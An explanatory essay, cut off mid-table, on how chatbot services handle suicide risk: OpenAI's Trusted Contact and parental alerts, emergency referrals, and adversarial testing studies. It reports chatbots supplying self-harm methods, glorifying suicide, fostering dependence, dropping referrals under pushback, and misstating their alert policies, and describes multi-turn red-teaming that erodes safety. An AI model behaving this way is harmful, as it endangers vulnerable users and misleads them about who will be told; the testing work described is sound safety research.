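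Before journalist Laura Reiley's daughter died, ChatGPT had urged her to reach out to someone. Reiley nevertheless believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. According to MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences*, the death left those who loved her asking whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to somebody who could have intervened.

The same article overstates clinicians' legal duty when it contrasts them with chatbots. It says the law requires clinicians to act when a patient expresses suicidal thoughts, typically by sending the patient to hospital, but clinicians treat many suicidal patients at home with a safety plan. They break confidentiality mainly when they judge the danger to be serious and imminent. US federal privacy rules then permit them to tell someone who can help prevent the harm, and state law or professional standards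 may require them to act. A clinician can question the patient, usually knows their name and address, and answers to a licensing board, whereas a chatbot company has only the text of the conversation and some account details.

Therapists' duty to report also did not help Rottenberg, because she had not told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT had warned her that it would report her, she might have stopped telling ChatGPT about them as well.

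### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact, a feature that avoids much of the conflict over confidentiality by letting the user decide in advance who may receive an alert. OpenAI described the procedure at launch and gives some further details on its current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

1. In the settings, an adult user names one other adult and gives that person's email address and, preferably, a phone number. The feature works on personal accounts but not in the shared workspaces that companies and schools use.
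2. The person receives an invitation that explains the role, and must accept it within a week. If they decline or do not respond, the user can choose someone else.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious suicide risk.
4. When it flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
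5. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

The user sees the notice before any human reviewer reads the conversation. This is honest and gives the user a chance to reach out for help themselves, which would probably be the best outcome. It also gives a user who regrets the disclosure time to play it down or, presumably, to remove the contact. The user sees the notice even if the reviewers later decide that the software was wrong.

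OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned self-harm, but the current help page mentions only suicide. Self-injury without suicidal intent may therefore not trigger an alert.

Leaving the chat out of the alert protects privacy and may make people more willing to enrol, but the contact then cannot tell whether the user has a plan for tonight or had a passing thought. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* partly makes up for this by advising contacts to ask plainly about suicide and, if the answer is yes, whether the person is thinking of acting soon. If the danger may be immediate, the contact should call the emergency services. If the person does not answer, the contact can try another way to reach them or ask someone else to check on them. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, because a friend may otherwise blame themselves for a message they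 saw too late. An alert could help more, without quoting the user, if it gave the time of the conversation and a simple level of urgency.

OpenAI's one-hour target covers its own review, not the contact's response. A friend asleep at 2 a.m. may not see the message until 7 a.m., and suicidal thoughts can peak and pass in that time. Letting users add a second contact would make a timely response more likely. If each contact independently had a 50% chance of responding in time, the chance that at least one did would rise from 50% to 75%. Because more people would then know about the crisis, adding a second contact should be the user's choice.

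### Finding the feature before a crisis

People have to set up Trusted Contact before they need it, but in September 2026 NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* found that many users might never hear of it. Neither the reporter nor her editor had ever seen a mention of it in ChatGPT, and neither had several other users they asked. A colleague then created a new account. ChatGPT asked her to choose a voice during sign-up but did not mention the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only when the reporter insisted.

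OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice mode and that the company was working on this. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That suggestion would probably come too late to help in that crisis, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation.

The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. Enrolment limits everything else the feature can do. Suppose that 1,000 users are in serious danger and 5% of them have a contact who has accepted. If the software detects 80% of those 50 people and half of the contacts respond in time, the feature helps 20 people:

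*1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 20*

Raising enrolment to 20% would increase this number to 80. At 5% enrolment, only 50 people would have a contact to alert, so the number could not reach 80 even with perfect detection and perfect contacts.

Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins specialist, told NPR that companies should ideally offer the feature to all users when they are not in an emergency. A deployer could offer it at sign-up, the way a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, and again a few weeks later.

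Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found the steps simple, though she thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow. Earlier in the year, she and her colleagues had held focus groups with people from their peer support programme who had all struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. The participants wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. This is good evidence that some people at risk would welcome the feature, but these participants already knew from their support group what it is like to tell others.

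Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, is less sure about people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden, which gives them a reason not to name a contact. A trained clinician can work through that belief with a patient and help identify the right person, and Lockman does not think a chatbot can replicate this. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

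Her doubt applies to Rottenberg, who had a therapist, close friends and parents who cared about her, and hid the worst from all of them. Rottenberg might have named her best friend as her trusted contact during a calmer month, or she might have left the setting blank. An opt-in feature works best for people who are already partly willing to let somebody know.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025. Once a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, trained reviewers check possible self-harm cases before OpenAI alerts the parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that some alerts will be false alarms, but that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. The alerts now also cover disordered eating and accounts that OpenAI has deactivated over violence. Parents, like trusted contacts, do not see the conversation.

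Parental alerts require weaker consent than Trusted Contact, because the teenager has to agree to link the accounts but the alerts are then on by default. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either side can end the link at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does. If the accounts were never linked, OpenAI has no one to alert.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents were slow at first. In November 2025, testers from Common Sense Media sent explicit messages about suicide and self-harm from accounts linked to a parent's. The alerts took at least 24 hours and sometimes more than 48 to reach the parent, and some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. By August 2026, OpenAI was aiming to notify parents within an hour of the message.

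The nonprofit tested this target after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. On the newly linked accounts that produced no alerts, testers had played teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour, disclosing the danger explicitly from the start. The same assessment contains a second set of results, from two older accounts that testers used for weeks:

| Account of a 13-year-old | Prompts sent | Prompts that warranted crisis resources | Alerts to the parent |
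|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August 2026 launch | 990 | 541 | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | Two, each within an hour of the testing on that topic |

Common Sense Media infers that the alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations rather than the severity of a single one. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. Four alerts are too few to establish how the system works. OpenAI's requirement that accounts be linked for about three hours may explain some of the missing alerts, but not all, because some accounts had been linked for longer. The results after the launch also suggest that alerts, when sent, can now arrive quickly.

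None of the alerts included the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier. The system sent no further alerts as the testers kept writing about suicide and self-harm. When the nonprofit tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. A call is harder to miss than an email, but a service as large as ChatGPT would need far more people to make the calls.

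Meta sends comparable alerts about Meta AI to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* announced them in July 2026 for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, with other countries to follow by the end of the year. Scripps News' *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026) reported that the company's parental alerts also covered Facebook by late October.

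Neither company has published evidence that its alerts reduce self-harm. OpenAI cites research showing that social connection protects against suicide, but this supports the aim of an alert more than the alert itself, which could start an argument or arrive too late. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried the alerts with a smaller group first to learn whether they improve outcomes for teenagers. Basic operating figures are also missing. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. They warn that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

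### How many reviewers it takes

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent receives an alert. She told CNN that the company has the staff to do this and notify parents within an hour. Golin doubts this and wants to know how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

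A rough calculation shows why those numbers matter. Suppose that a service flags 12,000 conversations a week and that each needs a ten-minute review:

*12,000 × 10 minutes = 2,000 hours a week*

*2,000 ÷ 168 hours in a week ≈ 12 reviewers at work at every hour of the day and night*

Each of those 12 places must be filled for all 168 hours of the week, so the company has to employ several people for each. The last column of the table assumes that each employee spends 35 hours a week reading conversations.

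| Flagged conversations a week | Hours of review | Reviewers at work at any time | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 57 |
| 120,000 | 20,000 | 119 | 571 |
| 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 1,190 | 5,714 |

The bottom row is about one conversation for each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, and the top row is 1% of that. False flags would add to either total, so a more precise classifier would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

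Even 12 reviewers would not reliably meet a one-hour target, because together they can read 72 conversations an hour and an average of 71 arrive. If arrivals doubled for four hours one evening, about 280 conversations would pile up, and the last person in the queue would wait nearly four hours. The service therefore needs spare staff at busy times and has to review the most urgent cases first.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that teenagers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore talk about distress differently, so reviewers need to understand the local culture. Reviewers also need to read the user's language, and even a language with few speakers needs a reviewer on duty overnight.

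OpenAI can limit reviewers' workload by having them read only conversations that could lead to an alert, which for Trusted Contact means those of enrolled users. The workload will then grow with enrolment, so a company should hire reviewers before it starts offering the feature at sign-up.

### Whether to call the emergency services

In August 2025 OpenAI was willing to refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat to other people, but not if they involved self-harm. A month later it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

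In April 2026, OpenAI still treated harm to oneself differently from harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. When users are at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. OpenAI's more recent guidance leaves the emergency call to the user, the trusted contact or the parent. OpenAI reserves the right to share information about trusted contacts with the authorities where safety requires it, but it has published no procedure for sending help when a user is at risk of suicide, even for teenagers whose parents it cannot reach.

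In July 2026 Meta said that it was building a way to contact emergency services if an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested an imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. This shows that a large company can run such a system, but not how many of those people were in danger, how many the responders found or what happened to them afterwards.

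Calling emergency services may be the only way to get help in time to someone who has already injured themselves or is about to. An ambulance can also come when a trusted contact is asleep, or when the person has not named one or has nobody to name.

Calling emergency services helps only if responders know where to go. An internet connection often reveals only the user's town or region, and a VPN can hide even that. Futurism raised this problem when OpenAI first described its police referrals for threats to others. It also asked how the company would prevent *swatting*, which is making a false report to send armed police to someone's home. Someone could do the same by faking a suicidal conversation in another person's name.

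There would be many false alarms at ChatGPT's scale. If OpenAI referred one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people in its weekly estimate, it would make 1,200 referrals a week, or about 62,000 a year, more than three times Meta's total. If half were mistaken, responders would make 600 needless visits a week, each taking a crew away from other emergencies.

A visit can also harm someone who really is at risk. In many places the police carry out these checks, and officers have sometimes injured or killed people in a mental health crisis. The visit may end in involuntary hospitalisation. This can keep a person alive during the crisis, but it can also frighten them and make them less willing to ask for help again. Some cities have mobile teams of mental health workers who can respond instead of the police. A company would have to find out which places have them, as it already must for helplines.

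A referral policy's effect on disclosure is the hardest to measure. Suppose that, among 1,000 people who would otherwise confide in a chatbot, the policy sends help to ten and leads 100 others to say nothing. An ambulance might save someone among the ten, but the 100 would lose whatever good a careful reply, a helpline or a trusted contact might have done them. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company cannot learn them by counting referrals, because that count leaves out people who stay silent.

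These drawbacks are reasons to use emergency referral rarely, but not to rule it out. A company could reserve it for cases where a trained reviewer believes the user is about to harm themselves or already needs medical care, the service has a reliable location, and quicker or gentler options have failed. The first option is to ask the user, who may agree to a call or give an address. The next could be a crisis line, whose counsellors can talk to the user and judge whether to send anyone. If the user is already hurt and cannot respond, the reviewer should not try the other options first.

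The model has to describe the alert policy correctly, whatever that policy is. Joshua Enneking's family say that ChatGPT promised a referral to the authorities that OpenAI did not make. Common Sense Media found the opposite error in September 2026, when ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, although the account had parental alerts turned on. A teenager who believed this could confide in ChatGPT and then feel betrayed when a parent received an alert. The software should give the model the account's alert settings whenever the subject comes up.

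### When the contact is unsafe

An alert can endanger a user if it goes to someone who might harm them. One of Common Sense Media's testers posed as a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. None of the testers' accounts triggered an alert, so the test does not show what OpenAI's reviewers would have done. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's announcement of parental controls did not explain how it would handle a child at risk from a parent.

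Before alerting a parent, reviewers should check the conversation for signs that the home is unsafe. If they find any, they should hold the alert and direct the teenager to a crisis line or another adult. Local law may also require a report to child protection services. Holding the alert has its own risk, because a teenager who is afraid of getting into trouble may exaggerate a parent's anger. Somebody trained in child protection should make this decision, and they will need more than ten minutes to do so.

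Letting teenagers name a second adult in advance would make the decision easier. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight, but a teenager can still link to only one parent or guardian. An aunt or a school counsellor might be safer, as long as the parent cannot veto the choice or see the alert.

Leaving the chat out of the alert matters more when a family is hostile. A parent then learns from the alert that their child may be suicidal, but not that the child is gay, pregnant or planning to leave home. The parent may still demand to see the phone, so the alert should advise against searching it and suggest how to start a calm conversation.

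Adults choose their own contact, but relationships change. A partner who seemed trustworthy may later become violent, and a controlling partner may insist on being named. A user can remove the contact at any time, but OpenAI's guidance indicates that the contact is notified of the removal, which could provoke someone the user is trying to escape. Deployers should let users turn off alerts without notifying the contact. They should also privately ask users every few months whether the contact is still the right person.

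## Testing the model and the whole product

A deployer needs to find the faults in these protections before a user in crisis encounters them. This requires *adversarial testing*, in which simulated users or expert testers try to make the service fail.

Early tests mostly used single questions. In 2025 McBain, Cantor and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a well-known example, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For questions between these extremes, the level of risk made little difference to whether the chatbots answered.

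The study repeated each question, which was a strength because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But it asked each one separately, so a chatbot could have done well and still, many messages into a real conversation, have advised someone to keep a suicide plan secret.

Newer tests simulate whole conversations. A deployer can combine the best of them into one procedure:

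1. Clinicians define what counts as a failure, including omissions and over-refusal.
2. They write profiles of users who differ in age, circumstances, level of risk and willingness to talk about it.
3. A language model plays each user. In some conversations the danger grows, and in others the user only hints at it, turns down help or pushes back when the chatbot sets a limit.
4. Another model grades the conversations against the clinicians' definitions.
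5. Clinicians grade a sample without seeing the model's grades, and the testers compare the two.
6. The testers repeat the conversations in the finished app.
7. They run everything again after any change to the model, system prompt, classifier or interface.

### Turning clinical judgement into a test

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a free test from the mental health company Spring Health that covers most of the steps before the app itself. The test has 100 simulated users: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The last 10 are a control group, because without them a chatbot that treated everyone as an emergency would look safe. The users also differ in age, isolation, access to care and how openly they disclose. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns.

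The grading model answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, on five subjects: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of an AI. In an early version, the model gave only final ratings, so its designers could not tell why a chatbot had received a low one. Developers can now see which question the chatbot failed on.

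In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier version to 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. According to the grading model, the chatbot failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in two it shared information about possible suicide methods. A test that checked only for forbidden content would have caught those two but missed the much more common failure to establish risk.

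### A user who does not give up

Thirty turns is long for a test, but someone who talks to a chatbot every night will exchange many more messages with it. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, published in September, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested longer conversations with three open-weight models, made by OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

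For short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch up to the model's sixth reply. They did this ten times for each model and topic. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and topic, up to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Topic | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
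|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the 51st. These are rates for individual replies, so the decline is not just due to longer conversations giving the model more chances to make a mistake. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, so the user did not simply become more extreme either. The decline fits a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies, though a request that sounds harmless can also rely on what came before.

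Neither topic was self-harm, so these figures don't directly measure how often a model fails a suicidal user. The simulated user was also more persistent than many people in crisis are. The models ran without a consumer app's safeguards, and no human checked the classifier's labels. The results are still useful for designing tests, because they show that a test that stops after the first reply can miss most of the decline, and one that stops after the sixth can still miss much of it.

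### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

A conversation can also become more dangerous because the user's condition changes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts and to an explicit suicide plan. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The study used the public versions of six products instead of connecting to the models directly.

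The researchers wrote six user profiles, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each with one version at the stage of suicidal thoughts and another at the stage of planning. A language model played the users in conversations of 20 turns. Three of the eight configurations tested used Character.AI, with characters presented as a friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of configuration, profile and stage, for a total of 960.

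GPT-5.4 then graded every reply. It gave credit for seven kinds of good behavior, such as encouraging human contact, and marked nine kinds of red flag, such as supplying methods of self-harm or playing down the user's distress. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five red flags.

| Service | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
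| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

When users moved from thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5 improved, with its share falling from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 red flags per conversation. The Character.AI characters became less likely to take the danger as seriously as they should have, even though users were now stating it more plainly. In 70.8% of the planning conversations with companion apps, the chatbot glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or supplied harmful instructions.

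Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still had one of the worst records. The companion apps often gave attentive, non-judgemental replies, but at the stage of suicidal thoughts they referred the user to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Testers who graded only warmth and recognition would have judged some of these chatbots much safer than they were.

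The red-flag totals count mild and severe faults equally. Most of GPT-5.5's flags were for drawing the user away from human contact, and on average it received none for supplying methods, so its 16.7% does not mean that it encouraged suicide in one conversation out of six. The evidence against the companion apps is stronger because serious flags were common there too.

The study has other weaknesses. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the red flags, but nobody reported checking GPT-5.4's labels against labels assigned by people. The grader may also have found faults more easily when the user's messages were explicit, which would exaggerate the change between stages. All six profiles reflect life in Singapore, and some of the users write in Singlish, which a chatbot may handle less well than standard English.

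### Teenagers who hint, refuse help or push back

People at the same stage of risk can respond to a chatbot very differently. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested the effect of those differences. The researchers work at Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded these into 983 versions.

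The software ran each conversation to a turning point, copied it and gave the simulated teenager a different response in each copy. If the chatbot suggested outside help, for example, the teenager accepted in one copy and declined in the other. The copies were identical up to that point, so any later differences came from the teenager's response or from chance.

The researchers tested 18 chatbots, each with and without a system prompt that identified the user as a teenager. The prompt also instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage the user to seek support from trusted people, and avoid romance and emotional dependence. The tests produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. A language model graded each conversation on whichever of 22 criteria applied to it.

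| Criterion | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| Not encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Refusing romance or sex | 26% | 5% |
| Not helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |

The prompt lowered every chatbot's overall failure rate. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%. With it, the lowest was 7.5%, for one configuration of Muse Spark 1.3, and the highest was 43.6%, for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

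But the figures in the two rows closest to self-harm did not change. A deployer that looked only at the overall figure would see a large improvement and might conclude that suicidal teenagers were safer. The prompt worked best on behaviour it explicitly prohibited, and did less to help the chatbot detect a danger the teenager had not stated.

Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before answering, which gives some idea of what went wrong. When a chatbot missed a risk in its reasoning, its reply failed 66% of the time. When it noticed the risk but did not plan everything the criterion required, its reply failed 58% of the time. When it noticed the risk and planned all the required steps, the failure rate was 14%. A developer should therefore train the model to decide how to respond to a warning sign as well as to recognise it. The cases in which the model noticed the risk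 may have been easier, which could explain some of the difference.

Chatbots broke several limits more often when teenagers pushed back. Without the prompt, pushback raised failure rates by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 11.8 for diagnosing mental health conditions. When teenagers turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. Some chatbots' reasoning showed that they dropped a referral because the teenager had already refused one. A chatbot should usually respect a refusal, but when a teenager is in danger, it needs to suggest another way to reach a person.

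The 43.3% is not the chance of failure in a single conversation. The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version, and there were about nine versions of each scenario. If each version had an independent 6% chance of failure, at least one of nine would fail about 43% of the time:

*1 − 0.94⁹ ≈ 0.43*

The versions are not independent because they share much of their text, so the real rate per conversation was probably well above 6%, but it was below 43.3%. Comparing the two prompts is more informative than either total because both were counted the same way. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic, and the researchers used the models through APIs, so they did not test the protections in products such as ChatGPT for Teens.

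### Searching for the worst case

Those studies estimate how often chatbots fail in chosen situations. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that searches for failures. The software keeps revising a simulated conversation until the chatbot does something harmful or it runs out of attempts, and it saves the worst example of each kind of failure.

The researchers define 28 kinds of failure by combining seven harms with four roles. The harms include blaming users, dismissing them and making them dependent. The roles distinguish a chatbot that starts the harm from one that joins in or passively lets it continue. This helps testers look for less obvious failures, such as accepting a false and dangerous belief without comment. Even trained annotators found these hard to judge, and the three combinations they agreed on least all involved the passive role.

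The search found failures in 91.4% to 99.7% of attempts across eight models. Without revisions to the opening attempt, the range was 52.9% to 87.3%. When the researchers limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to a single exchange, the rate fell from 98.0% to 16.0%, which is further evidence that single-message tests miss many faults. Counting refusals is a poor way to measure safety, because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far more often than the other models, yet the search still found failures in 97.0% of attempts.

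None of these figures estimates the risk to an ordinary user, because the software was designed to cause failures and counted anything rated at least two out of five for severity as a failure. Most of the models were also small or old. A developer should use this kind of search to find faults, and a fixed set of representative conversations to test whether the repairs worked.

### Whether to trust the grader

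A company cannot pay clinicians to read 32,555 conversations, so nearly all these results depend on a model's grades. Bentley and colleagues checked their model's grades unusually thoroughly. Six clinicians graded the 90 conversations, with three reading each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the main grading model scored 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view.

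These are good scores, but the grading models were weaker on the cases that matter most. Depending on the model, they caught 77% to 85% of what the clinicians rated as having "high potential for harm". The clinicians' ratings were not always a reliable standard either. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which are opposite ends of the scale. All six worked for Spring Health and trained together, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

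Percentage agreement can make a grader look better than it is. In Mock and colleagues' study, the grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those were decisions that a criterion did not apply. On the 58 occasions when both scored a reply, agreement was 0.66 on the same scale from chance to perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another across all the judgements was only 0.55. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the 18 chatbots tested. Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model as its own only judge and suggest combining several graders.

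Even a good grader can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations contain real failures. The grader catches 80% of them, which is 16, and wrongly flags 4% of the other 980, which is about 39:

*Reported failure rate = (16 + 39) ÷ 1,000 = 5.5%*

The true rate is 2%, and more than two-thirds of the reported failures are false. Clinicians should therefore read every flagged conversation, if there are few enough, and a random sample of those that passed. Reading only the flagged conversations would correct the 39 false flags but would not reveal the four failures that the grader missed.

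### Simulated users and real ones

Simulation lets testers study dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk, and repeat them exactly after changing the model. Its value depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people. Early versions of the simulated users in Belli and colleagues' test wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The designers had to instruct them to write more naturally and to leave when the conversation stopped helping.

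Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. They complained mainly about repetition, which the designers have since tried to reduce. A more serious problem is that the simulated users did not reliably follow their instructions. The clinicians' ratings of how openly users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. If a user who is meant to hint at suicidal thoughts states them outright, the chatbot faces an easier test than the one reported. Testers should have people read the users' messages and classify the results by what the users actually disclosed.

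Realism is also hard to judge. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people often write to chatbots more bluntly. People who have lived through a suicidal crisis, and teenagers for teenage profiles, could spot unrealistic details that a clinician would miss. The work can be distressing, so they should be free to stop at any time and have support available.

Real conversations contain things that designers would not think to write, such as the private code of shapes and colours in the Ash audit. But few real conversations involve a serious crisis, and testers cannot repeat them with one detail changed. The best use of consenting users' conversations may be to improve the simulation. If a model fails on 2% of simulated hints and 8% of comparable real ones, the simulation is too easy, and the testers can find out why.

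A clinician testing a chatbot can play a patient, improvise, and notice when a reply would frighten someone. But a clinician's time is expensive, so a company might have experts explore a new product first and then turn their findings into test conversations that software can repeat.

### The bare model and the finished app

Most benchmarks test a model through an API. Belli and colleagues deliberately score only the chatbot's text and ignore pop-ups, timers and any escalation to a person. This lets developers compare models before anyone has built a product with them, but it can make the finished app look better or worse than it is.

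In tests by Mock and colleagues and by Anthropic, a system prompt alone greatly reduced overall failures. A persona or a memory feature can introduce new failures.

Testing the public app, as Liao and colleagues did, shows how the chatbot behaves with its persona and the deployer's instructions in place. It also exposed a fault that API tests would have missed. In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter intervened only after 18 turns about an explicit suicide plan, and the conversation then continued. But Liao and colleagues graded the replies and did not systematically score banners or alerts. They also could not tell whether a bad reply came from the model's training, the system prompt or another part of the product.

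A company can separate these causes because it controls every part. It should run the same conversations on the model alone and in the finished app, and record four things: what the model wrote, what reached the screen, what else the interface showed and whether the service alerted anyone. If the model writes a harmful reply in 50 conversations and the app blocks 45 of those replies, the company has 50 faults to repair but only five users would have seen a harmful reply, and a single pass rate would reflect only one of those numbers.

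App tests also need realistic accounts. A new account has no memory, linked parent or history of warnings, so some tests must use accounts that are several weeks old. Testers should try both free and paid plans. They should also check the crisis banner, which disappeared from ChatGPT Health when researchers added normal laboratory results. If human reviewers handle alerts, the company needs a way to test this process without delaying help for a real person.

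### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a chatbot passes 300 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 by luck:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. There is a simple rule for any large number of independent tests with no failures:

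*Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests*

The last column of the table applies these rates to OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 1.2 million at-risk ChatGPT users a week, assuming one conversation per user.

| Independent tests with no failures | The true rate could still be | People affected each week |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

The true numbers could be much lower than these upper limits, but 300 tests without a failure are weak reassurance for a service of that size. The recommended version of VERA-MH has only 60 conversations with high-risk users. If a chatbot passed them all, its failure rate with such users could still be as high as about 5%, even if the conversations were independent.

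They are not fully independent, because each high-risk user appears twice. Repeating the same few profiles adds less information than testing new ones. Suppose that 300 conversations come from ten profiles, with 30 conversations each, and that results within a profile have a modest correlation of 0.1:

*300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77*

The 300 conversations then provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones, so if no failures are found, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.9% instead of 1%. An imperfect grader also raises the limit. If it catches only 80% of failures, the limit for 300 independent conversations rises from 1% to 1.25%.

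Testing after an update requires even more conversations. If the old version failed 1% of the time and the new one fails 2% of the time, a company would need about 2,300 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller test is still worth running before every release because it can catch a large regression, but it cannot show that the new version is just as safe.

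Cost is a poor excuse for running too few tests. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues estimated that evaluating one provider's model with VERA-MH cost about $220. At that rate, 15 times as many conversations would cost about $3,300. Writing enough different profiles and paying clinicians to check the grades would cost more.

Running more simulated tests cannot establish whether the simulation resembles real use. If a chatbot gives no harmful responses in three thousand simulated conversations with adults writing in English, testers still know little about how it would respond to a 14-year-old writing in Spanish.

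### What a test report should disclose

A test report should show what the company tested, how hard it tried and how certain the result is.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
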